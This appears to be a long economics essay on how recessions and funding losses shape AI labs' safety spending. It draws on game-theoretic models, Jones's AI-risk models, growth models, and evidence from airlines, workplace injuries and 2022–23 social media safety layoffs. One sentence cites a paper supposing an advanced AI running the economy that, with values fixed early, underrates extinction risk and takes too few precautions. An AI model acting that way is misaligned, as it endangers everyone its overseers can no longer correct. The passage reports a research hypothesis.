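In their numerical example, an unprotected firm has a 20 percent chance of causing itself a loss of 1,000. It can eliminate this risk by paying 185. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a 10 percent chance that its failure spreads and causes the same loss. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

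- If the other firm has protection, protecting itself saves the firm 20 percent of 1,000, or 200. It pays the 185.
- If the other firm has none, protection helps only in the 90 percent of cases in which the other firm does not ruin it. Protection is then worth 180, so it does not pay the 185.

There are two equilibria, one in which both firms pay and one in which neither does. Each firm loses 185 in the first and an average of 280 in the second, so both would prefer the first. In general, both equilibria exist when the cost is between *pL*(1 − *q*) and *pL*, where *p* is the chance of a firm's own failure, *q* the chance that the other's failure spreads to it, and *L* the loss.

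A computer virus can damage a whole network, so it is closer to a shared hazard than a bomb, which destroys only one plane. With the same numbers, protecting a computer is worth 162 to its owner when it has two unprotected neighbours and about 77 when it has nine. The value approaches zero as the network grows.

With three labs, the effect may be modest. If the chance that A ruins everyone rises from zero to 4 percent because of its cut, protection that was worth 200 to B is now worth 192, so B would still pay 185 for it. Only a lab that was already close to giving up its precautions would cut back in response.

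This seems to contradict Gan's payoff function, in which extra danger from A doesn't change B's choice. The results differ because Kunreuther and Heal's firm pays 185 whether or not disaster strikes, while a cautious lab in Gan's model gives up part of its future winnings, which it would also lose in a catastrophe. Extra danger from A therefore reduces the costs and benefits of B's caution together. A lab that reinvests all its savings in the race is closer to Gan's case. If its owners or staff can take the savings out before a catastrophe, Kunreuther and Heal's argument applies more strongly.

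### How one firm can tip the others

When there are two equilibria, a change by one firm can move all the others from one equilibrium to the other. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this tipping and give an example with three computers on a network. If unprotected, X and Y each have a 10 percent chance of catching a virus, and Z has a 50 percent chance. Any infection spreads to the whole network and costs each owner 1,000. Protection costs the owners of X and Y 85 each.

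The value of protection to X depends on who else is protected. Heal and Kunreuther give two of the figures, 45 and 90, and the other two follow from their formula.

| Who else has protection | Value of protection to X |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
| Only Y | 50 |
| Only Z | 90 |
| Y and Z | 100 |

X and Y are in the same position, so both pay for protection if Z has it, and neither does if Z doesn't. If Z runs out of money and drops its protection, X and Y therefore drop theirs too.

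If protection costs 85, X and Y start paying again as soon as Z does. If it costs 95, they pay while everyone has protection, because it is then worth 100 to them. But once Z's cut has led both to stop, Z's return raises the value of protection only to 90, so neither X nor Y wants to resume first. Z's temporary shortage has then caused a permanent loss of safety, unless X and Y can agree to return together.

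Sometimes no single firm can tip the others to the better equilibrium, but a group can. Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition. If each firm's failures are equally likely to spread to any of the others, the coalition consists of the firms that pose the greatest risk to the rest. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) add that it is also the cheapest group that can tip the others.

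Whether A can tip its rivals therefore depends on how dangerous its systems become, which may have little to do with how much it spends. Z is an extreme case, with a 50 percent chance of infecting everyone. A lab that adds a few percentage points of risk would have far less influence.

### What rivals can see and use

B and C can make up for A's cut only if they know about it. If they don't notice and stay at 10, A cuts to 6 and the total is 26 instead of 28.

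Yet letting rivals see A's spending can also encourage A to cut. Varian shows that when efforts add up and one contributor moves first in view of the other, total effort is the same as or lower than when both choose at once. If A could commit before B and C chose, it would spend nothing on safety. B and C would then spend 13.3 each, for a total of 26.7, and A's payoff would be 853 instead of 784. Dismissing safety researchers might be such a commitment, since A could not quickly rehire them. Under the weakest-link rule, visibility has the opposite effect. A knows that its rivals will match its spending but not exceed it, so it has no reason to start low.

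Uncertainty about other contributors also affects how much public money adds to total safety spending. Without that uncertainty, if a government took 2 from each lab after A's loss and spent the 6 on safety research, the labs would each cut their own safety spending by 2 and the total would stay at 28. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, public money may reduce private contributions by less than the amount the government spends, by exactly that amount, or by more.

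Another requirement is that labs can use each other's safety work. Some of it stays secret, and some works only on the model it was developed for. The next table shows the same calculation for labs that can use all, half or none of their rivals' work.

| Share of rivals' work that a lab can use | Each lab's safety spending before | A's after | B's and C's after, each | Part of A's cut that B and C replace |
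|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 4 | 12 | 67% |
| Half | 13.3 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 40% |
| None | 20 | 16 | 20 | 0% |

When labs can use less of each other's work, B and C replace less of A's cut. But A also cuts less, because it can't rely on them as much, and every lab spends more to begin with. Secrecy still isn't better for safety, because before the downturn a lab that can use every lab's work benefits from 30 units of safety work, compared with 20 for a lab that can use only its own.

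Even with full access, the same spending may not buy the same protection. If A had the best researchers in some area, 4 more units of spending from B and C might replace much less than two thirds of the protection that A's 6 units had bought.

The standard model also leaves out the prize, since each lab values its own speed without comparing it with its rivals'. Adding a prize need not change the result. Suppose a lab's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by total safety spending, and its chance is proportional to its speed spending raised to the power of 1.5. The labs again spend 10 each on safety before the downturn. After A's loss, A spends 4 and the other two spend 12 each. The result depends more on the assumption that the labs' safety work goes into a common pool, where each unit is worth more when the pool is smaller. This is plausible for published research but much less plausible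 for safeguards, which do not form such a pool.

The prize for winning the race can still affect how much protection the shared safety work provides. In Gan's model, when safety work becomes more productive, racing labs use some of the benefit to go faster. In one case, they raise the share of compute they devote to research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 66 percent. Across the cases he calculates, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety.

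Less productive safety work doesn't necessarily make labs more careful either. If each unit of safety work achieves a quarter less than in Gan's baseline, a month's delay never reduces the danger enough to be worthwhile for a racing lab. All three labs then put the maximum 95 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89 percent. So if A's cut deprived its rivals of findings their own safety work depended on, they might race harder instead of replacing the work A had stopped.

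## Economy-wide models of safety spending

Labs that can use each other's safety work spend less on it than they would if they decided jointly. Even a joint decision would reflect only the labs' interests, though a catastrophe would harm everyone. Economists use macroeconomic models to study how much safety would be best for society and how that amount changes with income and growth.

### How much risk growth is worth

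In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, a figure he chose for illustration. The society maximizes expected wellbeing, with extinction counted as zero.

In one model, a society that uses AI for one more year raises its consumption by 10 percent, at a 1 percent risk of losing everything. US estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the society should continue. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

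How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, that risk costs 12 percent of consumption from the start, and the society should not use the AI at all.

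In a second model, the AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit to only 7.1 percent, because wellbeing has an upper bound. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Longer lives directly offset the risk of extinction, since both affect people's chance of being alive.

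A recession barely changes the highest annual risk worth taking for 10 percent growth under Jones's formula. With risk aversion of 2, a 5 percent fall in consumption lowers the value of a year of life from 6 to 5.65 times consumption, which raises that risk from 1.67 to 1.77 percent.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

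In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The risk is 1 percent without safety spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the part that is still removable.

Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or about 1.6 years' worth of GDP over the decade. This lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

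| Assumption changed | Best safety spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
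| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Safety spending is lower than in the baseline when money is much less effective, because it buys too little, and also when money is much more effective, because a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also drew the parameters at random 10 million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. It was zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, such as an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent. The effectiveness of spending is especially uncertain, since nobody has measured how much existential risk a given amount of money removes.

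Jones's formula can give a rough idea of a recession's effect, though he does not study recessions. If income were 5 percent lower for the whole decade and the value of the future stayed the same, the optimal level of safety spending would fall by about 8 percent. If income were 5 percent lower for only two of the ten years, the recession would justify a cut of less than 2 percent, provided that society could spread the cost over the decade. By comparison, Lab A's cut from 10 to 4 is 60 percent.

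A downturn might also delay dangerous AI. If the danger came after 20 years instead of 10, annual spending would fall to 10.2 percent of GDP, but total spending would rise from about 1.6 to 2 years' worth of GDP. A delay is therefore a reason to spread safety work over more years, but not to do less of it overall.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a society as it grows richer. In their main model, better technology allows more consumption but raises the annual risk of catastrophe. The society can lower the risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a dangerous product or paying for a pandemic detection system. An imaginary planner chooses for everyone how much to give up.

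While the society is poor, extra consumption matters a great deal and the planner gives up none of it for safety, so the risk of catastrophe grows with technology. Once people are rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the planner moves more and more resources to safety and the risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve.

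In the model, if risk aversion is above 1, the danger falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually, even under the best policy. The model assumes that a society can use its additional wealth to reduce the danger without consuming less than before.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that wealth increases spending on safety. Works in Progress' *securing posterity* points out that the United States restricted daily life much more during Covid-19 than in the 1918 influenza pandemic, which was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. Two pandemics a century apart are weak evidence, though, because medicine, government and the ability to work from home had also changed.

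### When faster development lowers the risk

In this model, faster development can make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. If a level of technology carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a society that spends 10 years at that level instead of 20 halves the total risk it takes there. It can also afford more safety sooner.

In the paper's simulation, the annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe from now on, and a sudden jump of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

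The argument is weaker if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. Doubling the speed of development halves the time a society spends at each level of technology. If it also doubles the annual risk, the total risk stays the same, and if it quadruples the annual risk, the total risk doubles. The best policy response can make faster development safer, because a higher annual risk justifies more precautions. But the model probably exaggerates this benefit, since it assumes that one safety measure can protect against several new technologies at once. A pandemic detection system might do that, but protective equipment in one laboratory doesn't protect another.

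In a 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that when dangerous technology already exists, and stagnation is therefore unsafe, the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

In their 2024 model, a recession could also either raise or lower the annual risk. With the simulation's parameters, a temporary 5 percent fall in technology and income lowers the risk by 5 percent if the society isn't yet giving up anything for safety. If it is, the planner absorbs much of the loss by cutting safety spending, and the risk rises by about 1 percent. A real recession makes people poorer but leaves dangerous technologies in place. By the same formulas, the risk would then rise by about 2 percent.

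These results depend on good policy. If safety measures improve at their own fixed pace while development speeds up, faster growth can make a catastrophe certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another possible failure. An advanced AI that runs the economy may underestimate the risk of extinction and take too few precautions if its values become fixed before anyone realises that higher consumption raises that risk.

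### When it is better to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason to adopt a new technology slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back.

Waiting gives society time to learn whether the danger is real. In their example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if the danger is real, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, that probability falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 8 percent after twenty.

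In one model, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to introduce the new technology in every sector if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The best plan is slower when the technology improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Future gains are also larger relative to today's, so relatively little is lost by a short delay.

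Firms in the model adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until society knows more about its risks.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model seems to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth, but the two start from different situations. Society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is safe as long as it keeps the old technology, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's it is already in danger. If most of the danger from AI comes from models that nobody has built yet, a downturn that slows development gives society useful time to learn about the risks. That time may be less useful than Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies, because their society learns simply by watching, whereas much of what we know about AI risks comes from research that a downturn could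 also cut.

### What a single planner leaves out

None of these models includes rival developers. In Jones's model, a representative person pays for all the safety spending and gets all the benefit, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner. Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes private firms, but only one in each sector, so no firm has a rival to race.

Competition may weaken the claim that richer societies buy more safety. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The same fear could drive AI labs. A boom that makes the public willing to pay more for safety may also increase the reward for developing the technology first.

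Jones's model indicates how much a lab's narrower interests could affect its safety spending. He derives an approximate test in which a score above 1 means that some safety spending is worthwhile, and his baseline score is 3. A decision-maker who paid the full cost but counted less than a third of the benefit would therefore spend nothing, even though the best amount for society is 15.8 percent of GDP. Jones considers the outcome without government intervention almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

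### Research spending in recessions

The models above describe long-run growth, so they are of little use for predicting what firms do in a recession. Total business spending on research tends to fall in recessions and rise in booms, even though a recession is in theory a good time for research. Sales are low then, so a firm loses less by moving staff from production to work that will benefit it later.

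*On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007) explains why firms could concentrate research in booms even without a shortage of credit. A firm earns most from a new idea before competitors copy it, so it wants to introduce the idea when demand is high. Firms therefore do too much of their research in booms, when it takes workers away from especially valuable production.

Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, studied about 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004. They used records of missed payments to suppliers to identify firms that had trouble borrowing. Among the other firms, the share of investment that went to research rose when business was bad, as the theory predicts. The tighter a firm's credit, the more this share instead rose and fell with its business. This second pattern appeared only in industries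 that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security. Among the more constrained firms, the research share dropped sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much in good times.

A missed payment may also signal poor prospects, so credit may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the results give some reason to expect a cash-rich technology company and a lab that depends on investors to behave differently. They don't show how either would divide its research between speed and safety.

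Like other research, safety research takes a long time to pay off, and a lender can't seize and sell it if the borrower defaults. A lab short of credit might therefore cut it as readily as any other research, or more readily if it brings in no revenue. Barlevy's explanation fits safety research less well because a lab does not usually sell a method for preventing catastrophes. The lab therefore has no reason to hold the method back until demand recovers, and it loses little if rivals copy it.

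Society has more reason to keep safety research steady through a recession than research in general. The need for safety research depends on how capable models are, and a recession doesn't make existing models less capable. Researchers and chips may also be cheaper when other firms are cutting back. The uneven recovery in the French data is particularly worrying for safety research. If a lab's safety spending starts at 10, falls to 4 in each downturn, and recovers only to 8 the first time and 6 the second, temporary shortages lead to a lasting decline in spending.

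### Shocks that reach every developer

So far, lab A has lost money while B and C have kept their budgets. Real developers often depend on the same investors, chip suppliers and lenders, so a shock to one may reach the others even if none reacts to its rivals.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Both companies have also invested in OpenAI. People call such arrangements circular financing because some of the investors' money returns to them as sales. Both sides can benefit, since the lab gets chips and the supplier gains a customer and a share of the lab's future profits. But a fall in a lab's spending can also reduce the income of the companies that fund it.

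Suppose labs cut their chip purchases by 80 cents for every dollar of funding they lose, and the supplier then reduces its investment in labs by half of its lost sales. A funding loss could then spread through the supplier, with each dollar lost reducing its investment in labs by 40 cents.

1. A loses 8 and buys 6.4 less from the supplier.
2. The supplier invests 3.2 less in the labs.
3. The labs buy about 2.6 less, and the supplier cuts its investment by another 1.3.
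4. The losses keep shrinking and eventually add up to about 13.3, of which 5.3 comes from the supplier's cuts.

If the supplier spreads its cuts evenly, B and C each lose about 1.8. If they still spend 25 percent of their budgets on safety, each spends about 9.6 instead of 10. An outsider might conclude that they had copied A's cut, although they had only lost money. In the extreme case, every budget falls to 32, and the public-goods model predicts total safety spending of 24, compared with 28 when only A loses money.

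Debt can spread losses in a similar way. If one lab fails to pay for a data centre, lenders may charge all labs more, including those that could easily repay.

### Donors who own AI shares

Universities and non-profit organisations also do safety research and could in principle continue when labs cut back. But some of their donors have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

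Suppose a donor has a fortune of 100, with 60 of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent of the total each year. If the shares lose half their value, the fortune falls to 70 and annual giving falls by 30 percent, from 5 to 3.5, possibly just as labs are laying off safety researchers.

AI safety has suddenly lost donor money before. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, got its money from people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Benjamin Todd warned that a fall in AI shares could have effects similar to those of the crypto crash, though perhaps milder.

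Donors can protect grants by selling some of their AI shares early or by setting aside cash for several years of funding. But keeping the shares may also make sense, because they will probably rise in value if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research needs more money. A crash may slow AI and make that need less urgent. The case for keeping the shares is weaker if labs respond to a crash by cutting safety work much more than they slow AI development.

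Remmelt Ellen argued in another forum post that year, *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, that a crash would create an opportunity for new limits on the industry. Companies with less money might have less influence over lawmakers. But a crash could also persuade the public that AI was never as powerful as people had claimed, which would weaken support for spending on safety.

No published model appears to combine the business cycle, rival developers and a choice between speed and safety. The race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include rivals and safety but no recessions. The models of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner include neither rivals nor a business cycle, and studies of research over the business cycle do not separate safety from other research. A combined model would need to let funding fall for several labs at once, limit how much each can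 borrow, and let each choose its own safety spending. It could be used to test whether a modest recession, which hardly changes the best amount of safety for society, can cause much larger cuts by labs that are short of cash and afraid of falling behind.

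## What firms in other industries did when money was short

Airlines and factories also pay for safety out of budgets that shrink when business is bad. Outsiders can rarely see how much these firms spend on safety, so economists study the results, such as plane accidents and injuries at work. Most of these studies find that firms become somewhat less safe under financial pressure. But they mainly compare firms that are short of money with firms that are not, which resembles the case where only lab A loses funding. The cuts social media companies made to their safety teams, within months of one another in 2022 and 2023, are closer to what happens in a downturn that hits several rivals at once.

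### Airlines

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of sales) with its accidents the following year. She adjusted for the length of its flights, its experience, where it flew and industry-wide changes.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in Rose's data, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Rose also compared each airline with its own average over the period, in case some airlines had managers who were good at both making money and preventing accidents. The effect became larger and clearer, which makes that explanation less likely.

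The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. The same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents at these airlines, but had no clear effect at the largest ones. The accident figures alone are too imprecise to establish this difference, but Rose found stronger evidence in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin reduced the reported rate by 4 to 8 percent at small airlines and by 2 to 3 percent at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, though airlines may differ in how much they report.

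The study's main weakness is that planes rarely crash. The average airline in the sample had 1.3 accidents a year, and a fatal one about every six years. AI catastrophes would be far harder to study this way. If ten labs each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing one, we would expect a single catastrophe in ten years, which is too few to detect a 7 percent change in the rate.

A later study by Madsen, reported by BYU News, complicates the link between low profits and accidents. It covered 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident, so airlines close to their goal were the most dangerous. A small saving on safety may be most tempting when it could decide whether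 the airline reaches its goal. If so, a lab just short of the results it promised investors might cut safety spending more than one in much deeper trouble.

Like an airline, an AI developer pays for precautions against rare failures, and its customers can't easily check what it spends. But the Federal Aviation Administration sets safety standards for US airlines and inspects them, and insurers can charge careless airlines more. Rose suggests that stricter inspection may be one reason profits mattered less to safety at the largest airlines. AI developers have less outside supervision, so the smaller airlines may be a better guide to their behaviour. The comparison fails for a hazard that developers share, because one airline's crash doesn't destroy its rivals. Airline data therefore can't show how labs B and C would respond if lab A became more dangerous to them.

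### Injuries at work

Workplace injuries are common, so researchers have much more data on them. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 firms. The records covered about 25,000 workplaces, where roughly 4 in every 100 employees were injured each year.

Debt leaves a firm with less cash and makes further borrowing harder. Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percent of its assets), injuries per hour worked were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Debt from two years earlier also mattered, so a temporary shortage of money can affect safety after it ends. But the amount of cash a firm had made no clear difference once they compared each workplace with itself over time.

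Firms with more debt may differ from others in many ways, so the study also used three events that changed some firms' cash but not others'. The estimates below show how injuries per hour would change if cash flow changed by one standard deviation.

| Event | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In 2004, the US temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that firms brought home | 8.7% fewer with more cash | The effect is unclear in one of two tests that compare workplaces in the same industry |
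| In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up for firms with debts about to fall due | 11.9% more with less cash | The two groups differed beforehand, and their injury rates were already moving differently |
| Oil prices changed the income of oil companies that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces at 19 oil companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event gave or took away, so the exact sizes are uncertain. They acknowledge the problems with the financial crisis test and found similar results when they matched workplaces on one characteristic at a time. Results in the same direction from three unrelated events are stronger evidence than a result from any one of them.

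These cuts may not save firms money in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that an additional injury costs a firm about $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses. But the savings come immediately and the injury costs come later, which matters to a firm short of cash. They also note that companies don't generally track what they spend on workplace safety. Outsiders have difficulty telling what AI developers spend on safety too, and even the managers who cut a safety budget may not know how much they have cut in total.

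*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that a firm's workplaces become more dangerous after it breaks the conditions of a loan and its creditors gain more control over it, and attributes this to the creditors' demands for lower costs. This suggests that lenders could push an AI lab to cut safety work, though they might also stop it from taking risks with their money.

Workplace injuries are a reasonable comparison for a lab's ordinary product faults, which are also frequent enough to count, but a poor one for catastrophes. Workers know something about the dangers of their jobs and can demand higher pay for them, so an unsafe employer bears part of the cost. A lab that risks everyone's lives doesn't pay the public for that risk.

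### Why recorded accidents can fall in a recession

Recorded workplace accidents usually fall in recessions, which seems to contradict these findings. One reason is that people work fewer hours. Firms also cut overtime and hire fewer inexperienced workers, who are more likely to get hurt. And employees who fear for their jobs may not report an injury.

Suppose a factory normally records 100 injuries a year. In a recession, its employees work 10 percent fewer hours and report 10 percent fewer of their injuries, while each hour of work becomes 5 percent more dangerous. The factory then records about 85 injuries. Recorded AI incidents could follow the same pattern if labs released fewer models and employed fewer people to look for faults.

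Cohn and Wardlaw avoid the first problem by counting injuries per hour worked. Underreporting is harder to rule out, but injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day are harder to hide, and these rose by 6.5 percent with the same increase in debt. Their main comparison also removes any change that affects a whole industry in a given year, so the result applies to firms under more financial pressure than others in their industry. It does not show whether a recession makes all firms in an industry less safe.

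A 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, described by Cohn and Wardlaw, also appears to show the opposite. It found that firms with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. But the study was small and did not compare each firm with itself over time. It also counted violations rather than injuries, and a firm can spend less on safety without breaking a rule, for example by training its workers less.

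The Pump Handle reports that Caskey and Ozel compared firms by how close their profits came to analysts' forecasts. Firms that met or just beat the forecast had more injuries than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. This pattern resembles the one in the later airline study, but it doesn't show that firms in serious trouble protect safety. If cutting back on safety helps a firm reach its forecast, a similar firm that doesn't cut back will miss it. The firms that missed would then look safer partly because they include the ones that didn't cut back.

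### When social media companies cut together

Trust and safety teams protect the users of online platforms, for instance by writing and enforcing rules against hate speech and harassment. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in late October 2022. On 4 November the company laid off as many as 3,700 people, almost half its workforce (Berger, 2022, *Elon Musk could learn from Mark Zuckerberg when it comes to layoffs*). Its head of moderation said the layoffs affected only 15 percent of trust and safety staff. According to Fortune (2022), Twitter then dismissed an unknown number of contract workers, who did most of the moderation. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) describes further cuts in January.

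Meta, which owns Facebook, announced its first layoffs by 9 November 2022 and a second round the following spring. Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, cut jobs in January 2023. Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* reported large cuts soon afterwards at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. By spring, Amazon's streaming platform Twitch had laid off some of its safety staff, and Microsoft had cut a team that worked on ethical AI products, though Microsoft said hundreds of people still did such work.

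The next table compares known safety cuts with total job losses. Most of the job-loss totals come from Fortune (2023). Twitter gave the figures for its safety staff to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Company | All jobs | Known cuts to safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | From about 7,500 to about 1,500 | A third of trust and safety staff, including 80% of safety engineers |
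| Meta | 21,000 lost | No figure disclosed |
| Alphabet | 12,000 lost | At least a third of Jigsaw; at YouTube, two of five experts on hate speech policy and two of five on misinformation |
| Amazon | 27,000 lost | Some staff at Twitch |

Twitter's cuts were very deep, but these figures don't show that it cut safety first. The number of safety engineers fell by about the same proportion as the whole workforce, and total trust and safety staff fell by much less, although that total may include contractors. In lab A's terms, the safety share may have stayed the same or risen while safety spending dropped.

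*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found more hate speech and more signs of automated accounts on Twitter after Musk bought it, at least for a time. But besides cutting staff, Musk relaxed some rules and reinstated more than 6,000 banned users, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the staff cuts.

### Did Twitter give the others cover?

In *'It's an especially bad time'* (Duffy, 2023), Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, says that Twitter "provided cover" for other companies by moving first. On this view, Meta could cut its safety teams with less damage to its reputation because Twitter had already cut more. A common shock could instead explain the timing. Advertising had weakened and technology shares had fallen during 2022, so the companies might have cut at the same time even if none had watched the others.

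The timing of the first cuts suggests a common shock more than imitation of Twitter. Meta announced its layoffs five days after Twitter's, which was hardly enough time to plan them in response. That month, Meta cut 13 percent of its staff, the payments company Stripe 14 percent and the ride-hailing company Lyft 13 percent. Stripe and Lyft did not need Twitter's example to reduce their moderation teams. Technology companies cut nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and more than 101,000 in early 2023.

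Twitter's example could have had more influence on the later rounds of cuts, after rivals had seen that the site still worked with far fewer people. In June 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of its rival Meta, said that Musk's changes were probably good for the industry. Business Insider quoted him as saying that others had agreed with such changes but "may have been a little shy about doing them". This closely matches the claim that Twitter made it easier for other firms to make cuts, but Zuckerberg was talking about reducing layers of management and making companies more technical, not about safety teams. Musk also said that other chief executives had felt emboldened, though he named none and had an interest in saying so.

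Jigsaw lost at least a third of its staff and two small expert groups at YouTube lost two fifths of theirs, while Alphabet as a whole lost a much smaller proportion of its workforce. An equal cut across the company can't explain this difference. Imitation might, but so might the tendency of firms under pressure to cut work whose benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure.

An invented example shows what separating these causes would require. Suppose a common shock reduces every company's budget by 13 percent, and company B cuts its safety spending from 10 to 6 after company A makes a large cut.

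1. A proportional cut would have taken B's safety spending to 8.7.
2. A similar company that lost as much money, but whose reputation does not depend on comparisons with A, cuts its safety spending to 7. The extra 1.7 suggests that safety is easier to cut than other work.
3. B goes down to 6. The last 1 could be imitation, provided that the two companies are alike in every other respect.

Nobody can do this calculation for the social media companies, because they did not publish regular figures for their safety staff. Meta would not even give Duffy details of who was losing their jobs.

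Some evidence suggests that lack of money was not the only reason social media companies cut back on trust and safety. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped 17 policies against hate speech, harassment and misinformation between November 2022 and November 2023. Dropping a policy saves the cost of enforcing it, but it may also reflect a change in what the company wants to allow. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes layoffs and weaker policies continuing into 2025, long after the 2022 downturn. If a temporary lack of cash had been the only cause, the teams should have recovered by then.

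Other pressures can explain much of this without imitation. Platformer mentions growing political pressure on platforms to stop removing misinformation. People Duffy interviewed pointed to the lack of new laws, the race to release AI products and constant criticism of companies however much they spent. The common shock therefore probably explains when most of the cuts began. Twitter's example may have made later cuts to safety teams easier, but the only direct evidence is a few remarks.

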